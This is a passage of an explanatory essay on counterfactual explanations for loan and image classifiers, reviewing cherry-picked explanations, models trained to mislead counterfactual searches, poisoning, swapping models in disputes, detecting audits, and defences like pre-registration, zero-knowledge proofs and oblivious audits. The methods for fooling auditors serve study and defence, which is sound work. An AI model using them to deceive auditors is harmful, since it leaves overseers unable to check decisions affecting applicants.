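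With explanation-only access, the auditor sees only what applicants were sent. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable in this setting if nothing limits the possible models, methods and rules. Some combination of model and method could produce any explanation one could write down, so every conceivable explanation is a candidate. To clear the provider, the auditor would have to show that no candidate ranks above the reported one, and no procedure can do this when both the candidates and the ranking are unrestricted. The proof relies on very permissive assumptions, and real auditors usually know something about the model, method or rule. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so there are finitely many candidates in practice, though far too many to check. If the provider has committed to a rule, the auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one better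 candidate, but ruling it out requires checking them all.

Even a little knowledge about the model can help detect misleading explanations. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear scorecard, which adds up points for each feature, as the invented loan model does. In such a model, higher income either always helps or always hurts. If the bank tells women that they needed to earn more than €50,000 and men that they needed to earn less, the explanations can't all come from the scorecard it described.

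Applicants might also pool their explanations and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved that this can take an impractically large number of queries when each explanation describes the model's behaviour only around one case, especially if the model has many features. Each explanation covers a small region, and with many features two applicants seldom fall into the same one. The applicants then can't rule out that the provider made the explanations up.

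### Explanation hacking

Selecting counterfactuals can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares the search for suitable counterfactuals with p-hacking in the social sciences, where researchers try different variables and stopping points until a result is statistically significant. A search program can generate thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so someone has to filter them and will tend to keep the ones that suit the company, the developer or the applicant.

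Sullivan and Kasirzadeh mainly criticize the practice of giving people explanations they can act on, which many researchers regard as the ethical ideal. A bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mainly because of age. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Only the second explanation is useful to the applicant, but it hides the main reason for the refusal and makes the refusal look like the applicant's own responsibility. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to the case of a landlord whose building contained flammable materials that broke safety regulations, so that a fire spread quickly. He could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had owned no furniture and lined their walls with fountains.

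One proposed remedy is to require that every explanation first help people understand the decision. Providers would always have to report the core features behind it, and could add advice only if they called it a recommendation rather than an explanation. They would also "pre-register" their method, as scientists register a study before collecting data, by writing down their assumptions and how they choose between conflicting counterfactuals. They would then have to follow that method even when it gave an applicant an explanation that nobody liked.

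Pre-registration addresses omittance because it fixes the rule before anyone has seen the results. The demand for core features is harder to meet. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh suggest looking for features that matter across many people's counterfactuals, but they acknowledge that they have no worked-out method and that philosophers disagree about what makes a factor central. In the invented loan model, whether postcode or income is the core reason depends on how one compares a move across town with a raise. This is the problem of the distance measure again, and a provider could also exploit the freedom to choose that comparison.

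### Training a model to mislead the search

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a provider can instead build the deception into the model, so that even an auditor who runs the search gets a misleading answer. The auditor in the paper wants to know whether refused women have to change as much as refused men to be approved, and compares the average distance to the counterfactual in the two groups. The provider wants to pass this test and still make approval easy for men.

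The attack works because common search programs stop at a local minimum, which depends on where they start. The provider looks for a small fixed change to an application, called the perturbation, and trains the model so that a search from a man's real data ends at a distant counterfactual, but adding the perturbation first leads the search to a near one. In one example, the perturbation adds half a year to a man's age.

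Training has two stages. The first chooses the perturbation together with the model's weights, and minimises

prediction error + how far men's perturbed applications fall short of approval + size of the perturbation

The second keeps the perturbation fixed and adjusts the weights to minimise

prediction error + men's average distance when the search starts from the perturbed data + (women's average distance − men's average distance)²

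The squared term uses searches that start from the real data, so it makes the two groups look alike to the auditor. The middle term creates the hidden advantage. To adjust the weights, the provider must know how a small change in each weight would move the counterfactual that the search finds. Slack and colleagues derived a formula for this that requires knowing only the quantity the search minimises, not how the search program works.

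Slack and colleagues attacked four search methods, including DiCE and the original method of Wachter and colleagues, on two data sets. One describes US communities by 99 numerical features and is used to predict violent crime, with majority-Black communities as the disadvantaged group. The other contains German credit applications, with women as the disadvantaged group. The strongest result was for Wachter and colleagues' method on the crime data. Without the perturbation, the average distance was 35.7 for majority-Black communities and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would see equal treatment. With the perturbation, the distance for the others fell to 1.8, a twentyfold reduction. The other three methods gave reductions of 2.3 to 4.5 times on the crime data, and the reductions on the credit data were around twofold. Slack and colleagues attribute the smaller reductions on the credit data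 to the search being able to change only seven features there. The manipulated models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one.

Slack and colleagues measured distance from the real data, not the perturbed data, so the small change would also have flipped the decision for the original case. The search failed to find this nearby counterfactual. The attack therefore worked because of a flaw in the search, not in the idea of a nearest counterfactual, and a search guaranteed to find the nearest flip would have exposed it.

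Slack and colleagues tried three partial defences against the attack on Wachter and colleagues' method, using the crime data. Adding random noise to the starting point cut the advantage from 20 times to 1.2 times, although the model the provider could train under this condition was also less accurate (75% instead of 81%). Starting from an entirely random point cut the advantage to 4.3 times. Letting the search change fewer features and using a smaller model also helped, but the smaller model's accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. Wachter and colleagues had recommended several random starts, so the attack works best on auditors who skip that step. The attack also assumes that the provider knows which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues left open whether a model trained to fool one method would fool another.

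Later work showed that counterfactuals can also be manipulated through the training data and the choice of model. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, showed that corrupted training data can make counterfactuals require larger changes from one person, a group or everybody. Such an attack needs access only to the data, so someone other than the provider could carry it out.

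*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider who responds to a dispute by producing a different model. One way to do this is to edit the weights directly. A model made of many decision trees scores a person by adding up one value from each tree. If there are enough of these values, the provider can adjust them so that the changes add up for one person and cancel out for everybody else. On four data sets about credit, income and reoffending, Chou and colleagues could reverse the decision for any person in the validation data, with one exception, while keeping the model's error within 1% of the best model's.

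The provider can instead train thousands of ordinary models and keep the one that gives the desired answer. With the same limit on error, at least one model reversed the original decision for 4.6% of people in the Adult data and 48.5% in the German credit data. When the models also had to pass further checks of accuracy and fairness, the figures fell to 3.4% and 35%. These experiments changed decisions, not explanations, but a bank could search in the same way for a model that still refuses the applicant without depending on the postcode in that case. Counterfactuals that are true of this new model would be false of the model that made the decision.

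A provider can also train a model with explanations in mind without misleading anyone. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) proposes a way to train models so that their counterfactuals are plausible and people can act on them. If the nearest change that would flip the decision on an applicant really is realistic, reporting it does not mislead the applicant. In the attack by Slack and colleagues, by contrast, the reported change is not the nearest one.

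### Which defences work against what

| Defence | Against picking an explanation | Against a model trained to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Search method, seeds and ranking rule published before any decision | Works if the provider keeps to them | Doesn't work, because the agreed search gives the misleading result |
| The same details published afterwards | Weak, because the provider can fit them to the explanation | Doesn't work |
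| Cryptographic proof that the provider followed the procedure | Works | Doesn't work |
| Random starting points, or a search that guarantees the nearest flip | Doesn't work, because the provider still chooses what to report | Weakens or defeats the attack |
| The auditor's own queries to the model | Can find the hidden dependence | Can find the hidden dependence |

Hinns and colleagues recommend the measures in the first row. For methods that need random numbers, they want policy to set the seeds or require results to be averaged over many seeds. They also suggest that sectors such as banking agree on a common specification, which would take the choice away from individual providers. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidelines and standards and 11 court rulings on models in areas such as credit, hiring and criminal justice. All the areas required some documentation, and most allowed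 regulators or courts to ask for code or data, but none required pre-registration. For models in constant use, Chou and colleagues recommend that firms keep dated versions, so that the model examined is the one that made the decision.

If a bank refuses to publish its model, applicants have to trust that it followed the agreed procedure. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) replaces that trust with cryptography. The bank first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then sends each explanation with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the applicant that the bank computed the explanation correctly from those weights and reveals nothing else about them. The random numbers used in the explanation combine a secret value from the bank with one from the applicant, so the bank can't try different seeds until it likes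 the result.

Yadav and colleagues built the system for LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple model around the case. On small neural networks, a proof took at most about a minute and a half to produce and a fraction of a second to check. One variant, whose proofs took about five minutes, begins by looking for a nearby point with the opposite decision. This is close to a counterfactual search, so the method should carry over to counterfactual explanations, at least for small models. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop a provider who has trained the model itself to mislead. The proof would then certify only that the misleading explanation was computed correctly.

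### Asking the model instead of the provider

An auditor who can query the model freely doesn't need the provider's explanations. To find out whether the postcode matters, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and check whether any pair gets different decisions. In the first invented loan model, the decisions differ for every applicant who would score between −0.7 and 0 in postcode group 0. The provider can't hide this by choosing a distance measure or starting point, because the test doesn't search for the nearest application that flips the decision.

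*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how many pairs this takes. If a share ε of all pairs get different decisions, an auditor needs on the order of (1/ε) × log(1/δ) random pairs to limit the probability of missing the dependence to δ. If the dependence shows in 1% of pairs, about 300 random pairs give a 95% chance of finding it. Rarer dependences take more pairs, and a random test could miss one that affects only a few unusual applicants.

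True explanations can save some of this work. If a model is linear and its features can vary continuously, the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance changes every feature in proportion to its weight, so an auditor can tell from that one counterfactual which features the model uses. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute changes to each feature, the nearest counterfactual would typically reveal only one of the features the model uses. The straight-line shortcut also requires the provider to answer truthfully, which is in doubt here.

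Finding the particular perturbation in a model like that of Slack and colleagues is harder than testing whether one named feature matters, because 99 features allow a great many small changes. The auditor can still search from many starting points, using a method the provider doesn't know in advance.

Providers can mislead auditors by giving them different answers from those they give customers. In an attack published by Slack and colleagues in 2020, a biased model is paired with a detector for artificial-looking inputs. When the detector spots test cases from LIME or SHAP, another method that scores the importance of features, a harmless model answers instead. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats this attack and presents a quality measure, AXE, that always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. The paper covers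 explanations that rank features, not counterfactuals. An auditor with counterfactual pairs can avoid such detectors by using applications that look real.

Providers can also recognise an audit without any detector, because regulators usually announce it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements they returned. A few false answers can change the outcome of an audit. In a test with 200 men and 200 women, each altered answer changes the gap between their approval rates by half a percentage point, so two can hide a gap of one point.

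Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the provider which answers the auditor will use. The provider must commit to decisions on a much larger set of cases, and the auditor retrieves a secret selection of them through a cryptographic protocol. A provider who wants to cheat must therefore falsify answers across the whole set. The auditor detects this using cases whose true answers it already knows, for instance from an ordinary customer's application. In the paper's experiments, when the set was twice the size of the selection, the chance of detection often roughly doubled, but it stayed very low on a data set in which one group made up only 8% of the cases.

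Cases with known answers help only if the provider can't guess which ones the auditor has. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove that if the provider knows what the auditor expects, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. They therefore advise auditors to collect their own labelled cases and keep them private. Pairs that differ only in postcode are easy to spot in a batch, so auditors are safer submitting the two applications separately, through the channel customers use.

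## Decision flips caused by changes that are meaningless to people

Even if a bank is honest and its search program works perfectly, the smallest change that flips the model's decision can be one that nobody would regard as a reason. This is common with models that classify photographs, which receive numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel. For these models, the smallest change is often a pattern of altered pixels too faint for people to see.

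### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. Well-known cases include a 3D-printed turtle that a model classified as a rifle and a sticker that makes image-recognition software report a toaster. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a postal service that reads handwritten digits by machine and pays the sender €5 whenever a misread digit sends a letter to the wrong address. An attacker could collect the money by scattering dots around a 0 so that the machine reads it as a 5. Loan models have adversarial examples too. If a bank's model uses an answer about pets from the application form, an applicant might get the loan by claiming two more pets than she has.

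To find an adversarial example, an attacker looks for an input close to the original that gets a different decision. A search for a counterfactual explanation does almost the same, and Wachter and colleagues themselves called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the match is. They compared Wachter and colleagues' method with two standard attacks, treating the model as linear in the neighbourhood of the case. With suitable settings, all three methods make the same change:

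change = (target score − present score) / (sum of the squared weights) × weights

In the first invented loan model, the weights are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.7, and their squares add up to 0.5325. The applicant on €40,000 needs another 0.6 points. If distance is unscaled Euclidean and every feature is free to vary, the smallest change that adds 0.6 points moves each feature by 0.6/0.5325, or about 1.13, times its weight. That means €56 more income, 0.23 more years in the job and 0.79 of a step towards the other postcode group. The explanation and the attack would both consist of this altered application, which flips the decision although no real application could have a postcode group of 0.79.

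### What separates an explanation from an attack

If searching for a counterfactual explanation is the same as searching for an adversarial example, it is puzzling that the first is supposed to make decisions understandable while the second produces baffling errors. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call this the explanatory divide. Wachter and colleagues had proposed two reasons for it. One was that attacks use unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many pixels. The other was that the altered images are not possible worlds, because nothing like them occurs naturally.

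Browne and Swift reject both accounts. Other researchers had shown that changing a single pixel, the sparsest possible change, is enough to make a network misclassify most images. Adversarial images have also fooled models after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so they can occur in the world.

Browne and Swift argue that whether a counterfactual explains a decision depends on whether the change means something to people. People understand what an income or a grade average is. Even a counterfactual that changes an applicant's race explains the decision, because it shows why the decision should be disregarded. But the redness of one pixel doesn't help anyone understand why a network labelled a picture "building". The features that people would mention are spread over many pixels, and their arrangement varies from picture to picture.

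Browne and Swift suggest looking for meaning inside the network instead. If one of its units responded to hubcaps, we could explain a decision by saying that the network would have labelled the picture "car" if that unit had been more active. Some units do seem to correspond to a human category, such as sports balls, but others respond to cats, foxes and cars alike, or to things people can't identify.

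Freiesleben disagrees that meaning is the defining difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. The number of pets is meaningful to people, yet the applicant who invents two pets is attacking the model. Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A model that never made mistakes would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a picture of a 3 changed until it became a 9. A less important difference, according to Freiesleben, is that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different decision, whereas an attack only has to be close enough.

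Misclassification is a useful criterion when people can supply the right answer, as they can for most pictures. It is harder to apply to loans because, as Browne and Swift point out, when a bank uses a model to decide who gets credit, there is no independent truth for the decision to match. Freiesleben also suggests a criterion that doesn't need a correct label, which defines adversarial examples as small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly affect the prediction. The other postcode would then count as an adversarial change in the loan model if living there has no effect on repayment. But this criterion requires causal knowledge, which Freiesleben accepts is hard to get and may not even make sense for individual pixels.

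A test of a model's reasons needs both Browne and Swift's criterion, which shows whether a person can understand a flip, and Freiesleben's, which shows whether the model made a mistake. A person can easily understand the flip caused by two extra pets, but the model is not responding to a reason.

Freiesleben also explains why the same search tends to produce explanations for loans and attacks for images. Possible pixel combinations vastly outnumber training images, and images of different things are usually far apart. The nearest input that the model labels differently is therefore likely to be in a region with little training data. Loan data have fewer features with simpler relations between them, and the usual distance measures favour changing only one or two features.

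### Counterfactuals without support in the data

Models of tabular data can also decide arbitrarily where they have no training examples. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that crosses no decision boundary connects it to a training example that the model correctly gave the same decision. An unjustified counterfactual might lie in a small region where the model approves applicants but which contains no real approved applicant. Laugel and colleagues give the example of a physician using a diagnostic tool, who could be misled by an explanation that isn't based on any existing medical case.

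To measure how common this is, they drew a sphere around each test case, just large enough to reach the nearest correctly classified training example with the other decision. They filled the sphere with random points and checked which of those with the other decision could be linked to a real example through a chain of short steps. Where necessary, they extended the search beyond the sphere. On four data sets, between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The highest figure was for data on criminal reoffending, where an average of 27% of the points with the other decision were unjustified.

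Counterfactual algorithms return points in these pockets less often than such figures might suggest. Laugel and colleagues ran three algorithms on the cases at greatest risk, where more than a quarter of the relevant points were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the resulting counterfactuals were justified, depending on the data and the algorithm, and on the reoffending data the range was 94% to 98%. But an algorithm without access to the training data has no way to identify the unjustified ones.

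A linear model has no such pockets, because all the applications it approves form one connected region. In the invented loan model, the postcode counterfactual is therefore justified as long as the bank has rightly approved somebody in the past. This shows that the counterfactual is connected to real cases, but not that the other postcode is a reason to approve anyone. Support in the data may not rule out adversarial examples either, since Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments which suggested that these also meet their definition.

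### How people change a misclassified image

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, compared counterfactuals made by algorithms with ones made by people. They trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. It labelled 98.9% of the test images correctly, and they randomly chose 50 of the 107 it got wrong. For each one, 42 computer science students saw the network's answer and the correct answer, then drew or erased parts of the digit to help the program label it correctly. The researchers told half the students to make the smallest changes they could. In a pilot study, five people did the same with 30 quick sketches of objects such as helicopters and pizzas. Four algorithms, including Wachter and colleagues' method, produced counterfactuals for the same images.

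People, including the students asked to change as little as possible, changed the digits considerably more than three of the four algorithms did. The fourth algorithm, Revise, uses a generative model (a program that produces new images). Its changes were roughly as large as people's, but the results were often unconvincing. The network's average confidence was 0.94 for people's versions of the digits, 0.33 for Revise's and 0.59 to 0.66 for the other algorithms'. For the sketches, it was 0.71 for people's versions and at most 0.34 for any algorithm's. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, three algorithms altered a few pixels imperceptibly, and Revise found no counterfactual.

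The comparison has limits. Delaney and colleagues averaged everyone's edits to an image into a single picture, so the figures for people describe composites that no one person drew. Revise also did better than people on the digits, scoring 0.32 to their 0.06, on a measure that compares an image with its nearest neighbours in the data.

In the study, most of the algorithms didn't produce the explanations people would give. But the students based their edits on their knowledge of what a 5 looks like, not of how the network decides, so their edits are evidence of what people treat as a reason to call something a 5. The algorithms' edits are less helpful to look at, but they show that the network's answer depended on marks that make no difference to a human reader.

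These edits also reveal a gap in Freiesleben's criterion. The network had misread a 5 as a 3, and changing a few pixels corrected its answer. Since the altered image is classified correctly, it is not an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition. But the network reached the right answer for no reason a person would recognise.

### Realistic edits that expose irrelevant cues

Recent methods use generative models to change what a picture shows instead of its individual pixels. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build the classifier into an image generator through a layer of concepts that people can understand. A user can switch a concept on or off, and the generator adjusts the relevant parts of the picture. On photographs of faces, the method flipped decisions at least as often as earlier methods and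 distorted the pictures less.

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) developed a method for generating counterfactual images for existing classifiers. A large pretrained vision model first turns a picture into a list of numbers. A dictionary lists directions in which these numbers can move, many of which correspond to something visible. The method moves the numbers along one direction, staying within the range found in real pictures, and a generator turns the result back into an image. A flip counts only if the original classifier changes its decision on the new image and a check confirms that the intended feature changed. Bender and colleagues avoid the usual search along the slope of the classifier's score because it often produces adversarial noise.

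They tried this on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on railways. Some of the directions that flipped its decisions altered the body of the car, which is a good reason to change the label. Another direction changed the picture to a view down a receding railway track and produced 40 confirmed flips, although the track has no bearing on which kind of car is shown. Graffiti also flipped decisions.

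A person can compare the pictures before and after such a change and mark the direction as irrelevant. The altered pictures are then added to the training data with their original labels, which teaches the classifier to ignore the cue. After one round for the railway track, average accuracy across pictures with and without the cue rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, so errors fell by about a fifth.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this kind of repair with four other methods on small data sets in which an irrelevant cue was strongly linked to the right answer. Repair with counterfactuals was the most consistently effective. To show why such cues matter in medicine, they describe a model for detecting pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific markers, because the disease was more common at some hospitals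 than at others. A doctor who saw the diagnosis flip when only the marker changed would know that the model was not responding to the patient's lungs.

### The plausibility dilemma

Before the training step, Bender and colleagues' program discards counterfactuals that don't look like real data. This makes sense for the repair, but it also removes evidence that the classifier responds to changes that mean nothing to people. Even if the repaired classifier ignores railway tracks, an invisible pattern of pixels might still change its answer from passenger car to freight car, and the person reviewing the pictures would never find out. The method also can't reveal a cue that none of the directions in its dictionary captures.

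An unrestricted search would find the invisible pattern, but a flip caused by faint noise doesn't reveal a feature that a person could judge relevant or irrelevant. Restricting the search to plausible inputs makes the explanations readable but hides the model's reactions to meaningless changes. Without the restriction, the search may find only flips that nobody can interpret.

The hidden reactions matter for reasons-responsiveness because a loan officer who changed her mind over a speck of dust on the form would not show the understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require, even if she reacted sensibly to income. Testing a model for this fault requires changing details that shouldn't matter, including ones that no plausible explanation would mention.

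A plausible change doesn't necessarily give a reason, either. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared a method for making realistic counterfactual explanations with one for making natural-looking attacks, both of which search only among inputs that a generative model can produce. They proved that the two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generative model and may change every feature. In experiments, the two methods' results were more alike than those of methods that don't restrict the search this way.

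### Whether behaviour on impossible inputs matters

One reply is that the restriction loses nothing important, because a model's behaviour on impossible inputs doesn't matter. The bank will never receive an application from postcode group 0.79, and reasons-responsiveness concerns what an agent would do in possible situations. Optical illusions also fool people, but we don't conclude from this that people can't respond to what they see.

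The reply doesn't cover most of the adversarial examples that worry researchers, since those inputs are possible. An applicant can lie about her pets, and an attacker can print a doctored picture. Freiesleben argues that the dangerous cases are realistic inputs the model hasn't seen, and that completely unrealistic ones tend to lie further away. Adversarial inputs seldom arise by chance, but that matters little when someone has a motive to make them. The comparison with illusions does show that one adversarial example is not enough to call a model unresponsive, but the failures are not exceptional when changing a single pixel can change the label of most images.

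We can also learn about decisions on real inputs from an impossible one. The loan application from postcode group 0.79 changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it shows that the model uses the postcode, and this use affects real applicants. A flip in an isolated pocket of a random forest may be less informative because whatever produces the pocket, like the capped model's extra rule for high incomes, may have played no part in the refusal the applicant wants explained.

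For images, whether a flipped decision is evidence about the model's usual reasons depends on why adversarial examples exist, which is still disputed. Among the theories Freiesleben describes, one places adversarial examples in regions of very improbable inputs, and another places them slightly outside the range of real data. If either is right, adversarial examples may provide little evidence about how a model handles ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples arise because models use patterns that do predict the right label, but that people don't use and slight changes can destroy. In that case, the noise that flips a decision acts on the same patterns the model relies on for ordinary pictures, so the flip is direct evidence about what the model usually bases its decisions on.

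Freiesleben sides with Ilyas and colleagues, and doubts that a better distance measure would solve the problem. Many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any sensible measure would count them as close. Someone testing a model can still run both the unrestricted and the plausible search and report the results separately. The unrestricted search measures how small a meaningless change can be and still flip the decision. The plausible search finds recognisable features, such as railway tracks, and a person can judge whether those features should have affected the decision.

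## Why a model's input features are not the same as human reasons

A railway track is no reason to call something a freight car, but it is harder to judge whether a postcode or an income figure should have affected a loan decision, because these inputs are only records. A lender should care whether the applicant can repay and whether the bank treats people fairly. The records may be closely related to those facts or hardly related at all. A counterfactual explanation shows how the model responds to a record, so anyone who uses it to test whether the model responds to the right reasons also has to know how the record relates to those facts.

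### Proxies

A proxy is an input that carries information about something else. A postcode can indicate how often local people default on loans and, in a segregated town, their ethnicity. If the applicant from the loan example would have got the loan with another postcode, the model may be responding to risk, to ethnicity or to both.

Suppose the bank's data divide the town into four districts. The table shows how many points three possible models add for each district. The applicant lives in district D and is 0.6 points short of approval.

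| District | Past defaults | Residents | Model that follows defaults | Model that follows ethnicity | Model that follows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Few | Mostly majority group | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | Few | Mostly minority group | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | Many | Mostly majority group | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | Many | Mostly minority group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models would have approved an applicant from district A, so moving the applicant there doesn't distinguish between the models. Moving the applicant to B or C does, because defaults and ethnicity don't go together in those districts. A move to B changes the decision only in the model that follows defaults, and a move to C changes it only in the model that follows ethnicity. Neither move changes the decision in the model that follows both. If the town had no districts like B and C, no change of postcode could show whether a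 model follows defaults or ethnicity.

Even if a model uses postcode as a proxy for local default rates, it is responding to a fact about the applicant's neighbours rather than the applicant's own ability to repay. A counterfactual test can identify what the postcode stands for, but someone still has to decide whether that is an acceptable basis for refusing a loan.

Huang and Grote discuss a real case of this kind. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers whose hiring algorithm used the results of a personality test. His rejection led to a discrimination lawsuit. The most relevant counterfactual is that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. If this is false, it is hard to see how the test could have been the reason for his rejection. Even if it is true, he still has to show that he scored badly because of his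 disorder, and that the disorder had little or no effect on how well he could do the job.

Behm had reports from earlier jobs that supported the last point. Another candidate with the same score, whose disorder had affected their work, might not be able to make the same argument. Both people would have the same counterfactual, but only one could easily use it to contest the decision.

### Facts the model never receives

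The invented loan model receives an applicant's income, years in the job and postcode group. Suppose two applicants have the same values for all three, but one works for a company that has just announced it will close. The closure is a strong reason for caution, but the model has to give both applicants the same decision because their inputs are identical. No counterfactual search can find a change in the decision caused by the closure, because the model has no input for it.

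A list of counterfactuals includes only recorded features, so it doesn't reveal relevant facts that are missing from the model's inputs. To find them, someone has to compare those inputs with the facts that a careful lender would consider.

Some facts that are missing from a model's input features still affect its output indirectly. A serious illness, for example, may lower a person's income, which the model does use. But the model can't distinguish this person from someone who earns the same because they chose to work part-time for a year, even though a lender might have good reason to treat the two differently.

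A loan officer who knows about the closure could overrule the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their tracking condition to the whole system of people and machines, so a bank could track a reason that its model can't respond to. Testing the model alone would then underestimate how well the bank tracks reasons, and would overestimate it if the model responded sensibly to income but staff routinely ignored its output.

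The bank could also collect more data, but this could intrude on applicants' privacy. Barocas and colleagues describe this problem for a bank that wants its explanations to suit applicants' lives. In its explanation, the bank might advise someone to stay longer in their present job when they are about to move to one with better health insurance. To avoid such advice, the bank would have to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the bank would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their choices. A bank that wanted its model to respond to every relevant fact would face a similar problem.

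### Facts that count in different directions

The same fact can be a reason for a decision in one case and against it in another, so listing which way each feature should count (more income should help, more debt should hurt) is not a reliable way to test a model. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to count debt against applicants with lower incomes but in favor of those who earn more.

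Such a pattern could be sensible. On a low income, repayments on old debts use up money that the applicant would need for the new loan. On a high income, existing debts may show that other lenders trust the applicant and that the applicant keeps up with repayments. Suppose a bank's model includes this term, with both amounts in thousands of euros:

effect of debt on the score = 0.002 × debt × (income − 50)

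A debt of €10,000 lowers an applicant's score by 0.2 points if they earn €40,000 and raises it by 0.2 points if they earn €60,000. A tester who assumed that debt should always lower the score would report a fault for the higher earner, while one who had looked only at high earners might report a fault for the lower earner.

A change of direction can also be a fault, as with the capped model that refuses people for earning too much. To tell a fault from a justified change, the tester needs a reason why the fact should count differently in the two cases, and the scores alone don't provide one.

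Lenders can impose monotonicity constraints, which force the score to move in only one direction as a feature increases. Barocas and colleagues point out that explanations can be misleading without them. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed for five or more, so an applicant who follows advice to stay longer could stay too long and lower their score. But a constraint that makes debt always count against applicants would also stop the model from counting debt in their favour when it is a good sign.

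The direction can also depend on the exact decision. Lenders usually choose an interest rate as well as whether to lend. An applicant's income might justify lending at a high rate but not at a low one. Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who would accept only a low rate. She learns that a higher income would have got her a loan, but not that the loan would have been at a high rate. Getting a low rate might have required a different change, such as paying off debts.

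### Features that change together

Most counterfactual searches change some inputs and hold the rest fixed, but in life one change usually brings others. Suppose the applicant on €40,000 is told that €12,000 more income would have been enough. If they get the raise by changing jobs, their years in the job drop to zero and they need €60,000, not €52,000. If they instead wait two years for a raise from their present employer, the extra time adds 0.4 points and €44,000 is enough. Both cases involve "a higher income", but the income needed to pass the model differs by €16,000.

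Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose searching for the action that takes the least effort rather than for the nearest input. An action is an intervention in a causal model, which is a set of equations that state how each feature depends on other features and on background factors. The intervention sets one or more features to new values, and the equations determine the resulting values of the features that depend on them.

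In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model approves the loan if

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

The applicant has a total of $200,000. If only one input may change, the salary has to rise to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000. But in this example people save 30% of their salary, so the balance depends on it:

bank balance = 0.3 × salary + other savings

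To calculate the effect of a raise, Karimi and colleagues first use the applicant's actual data to work out the background factor. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the other savings must be $2,500. They then set the salary to its new value, say $85,000, and use the equation to calculate the new balance, which is $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000. The lender's formula now gives $85,000 + $140,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is just enough, although $25,000 had seemed necessary.

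Karimi and colleagues count only the effort of what the person does, not the changes that follow from it. By this measure, getting the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance directly, even though adding the $5,000 is the nearest counterfactual and looks like a smaller change because it leaves the salary alone.

A recommended change can also fail because features are linked. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who want a better site for a rice paddy. A counterfactual might recommend a higher altitude with everything else unchanged. But temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so the predicted yield at the higher site may not improve.

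They also tried the method on German credit data. One customer the model classed as risky was a 32-year-old man who had borrowed $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual made him six years older. The best intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort than acting on the nearest counterfactual. For 50 such customers, actions based on nearest counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the best interventions with one type of model and 65% more with another.

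These results depend on having the right causal model. Karimi and colleagues assume that it is fully known and leaves out no common causes of the features. For the German data, they assumed which features affect which, then fitted the equations. A follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), takes a probabilistic approach to cases where the causal model is uncertain.

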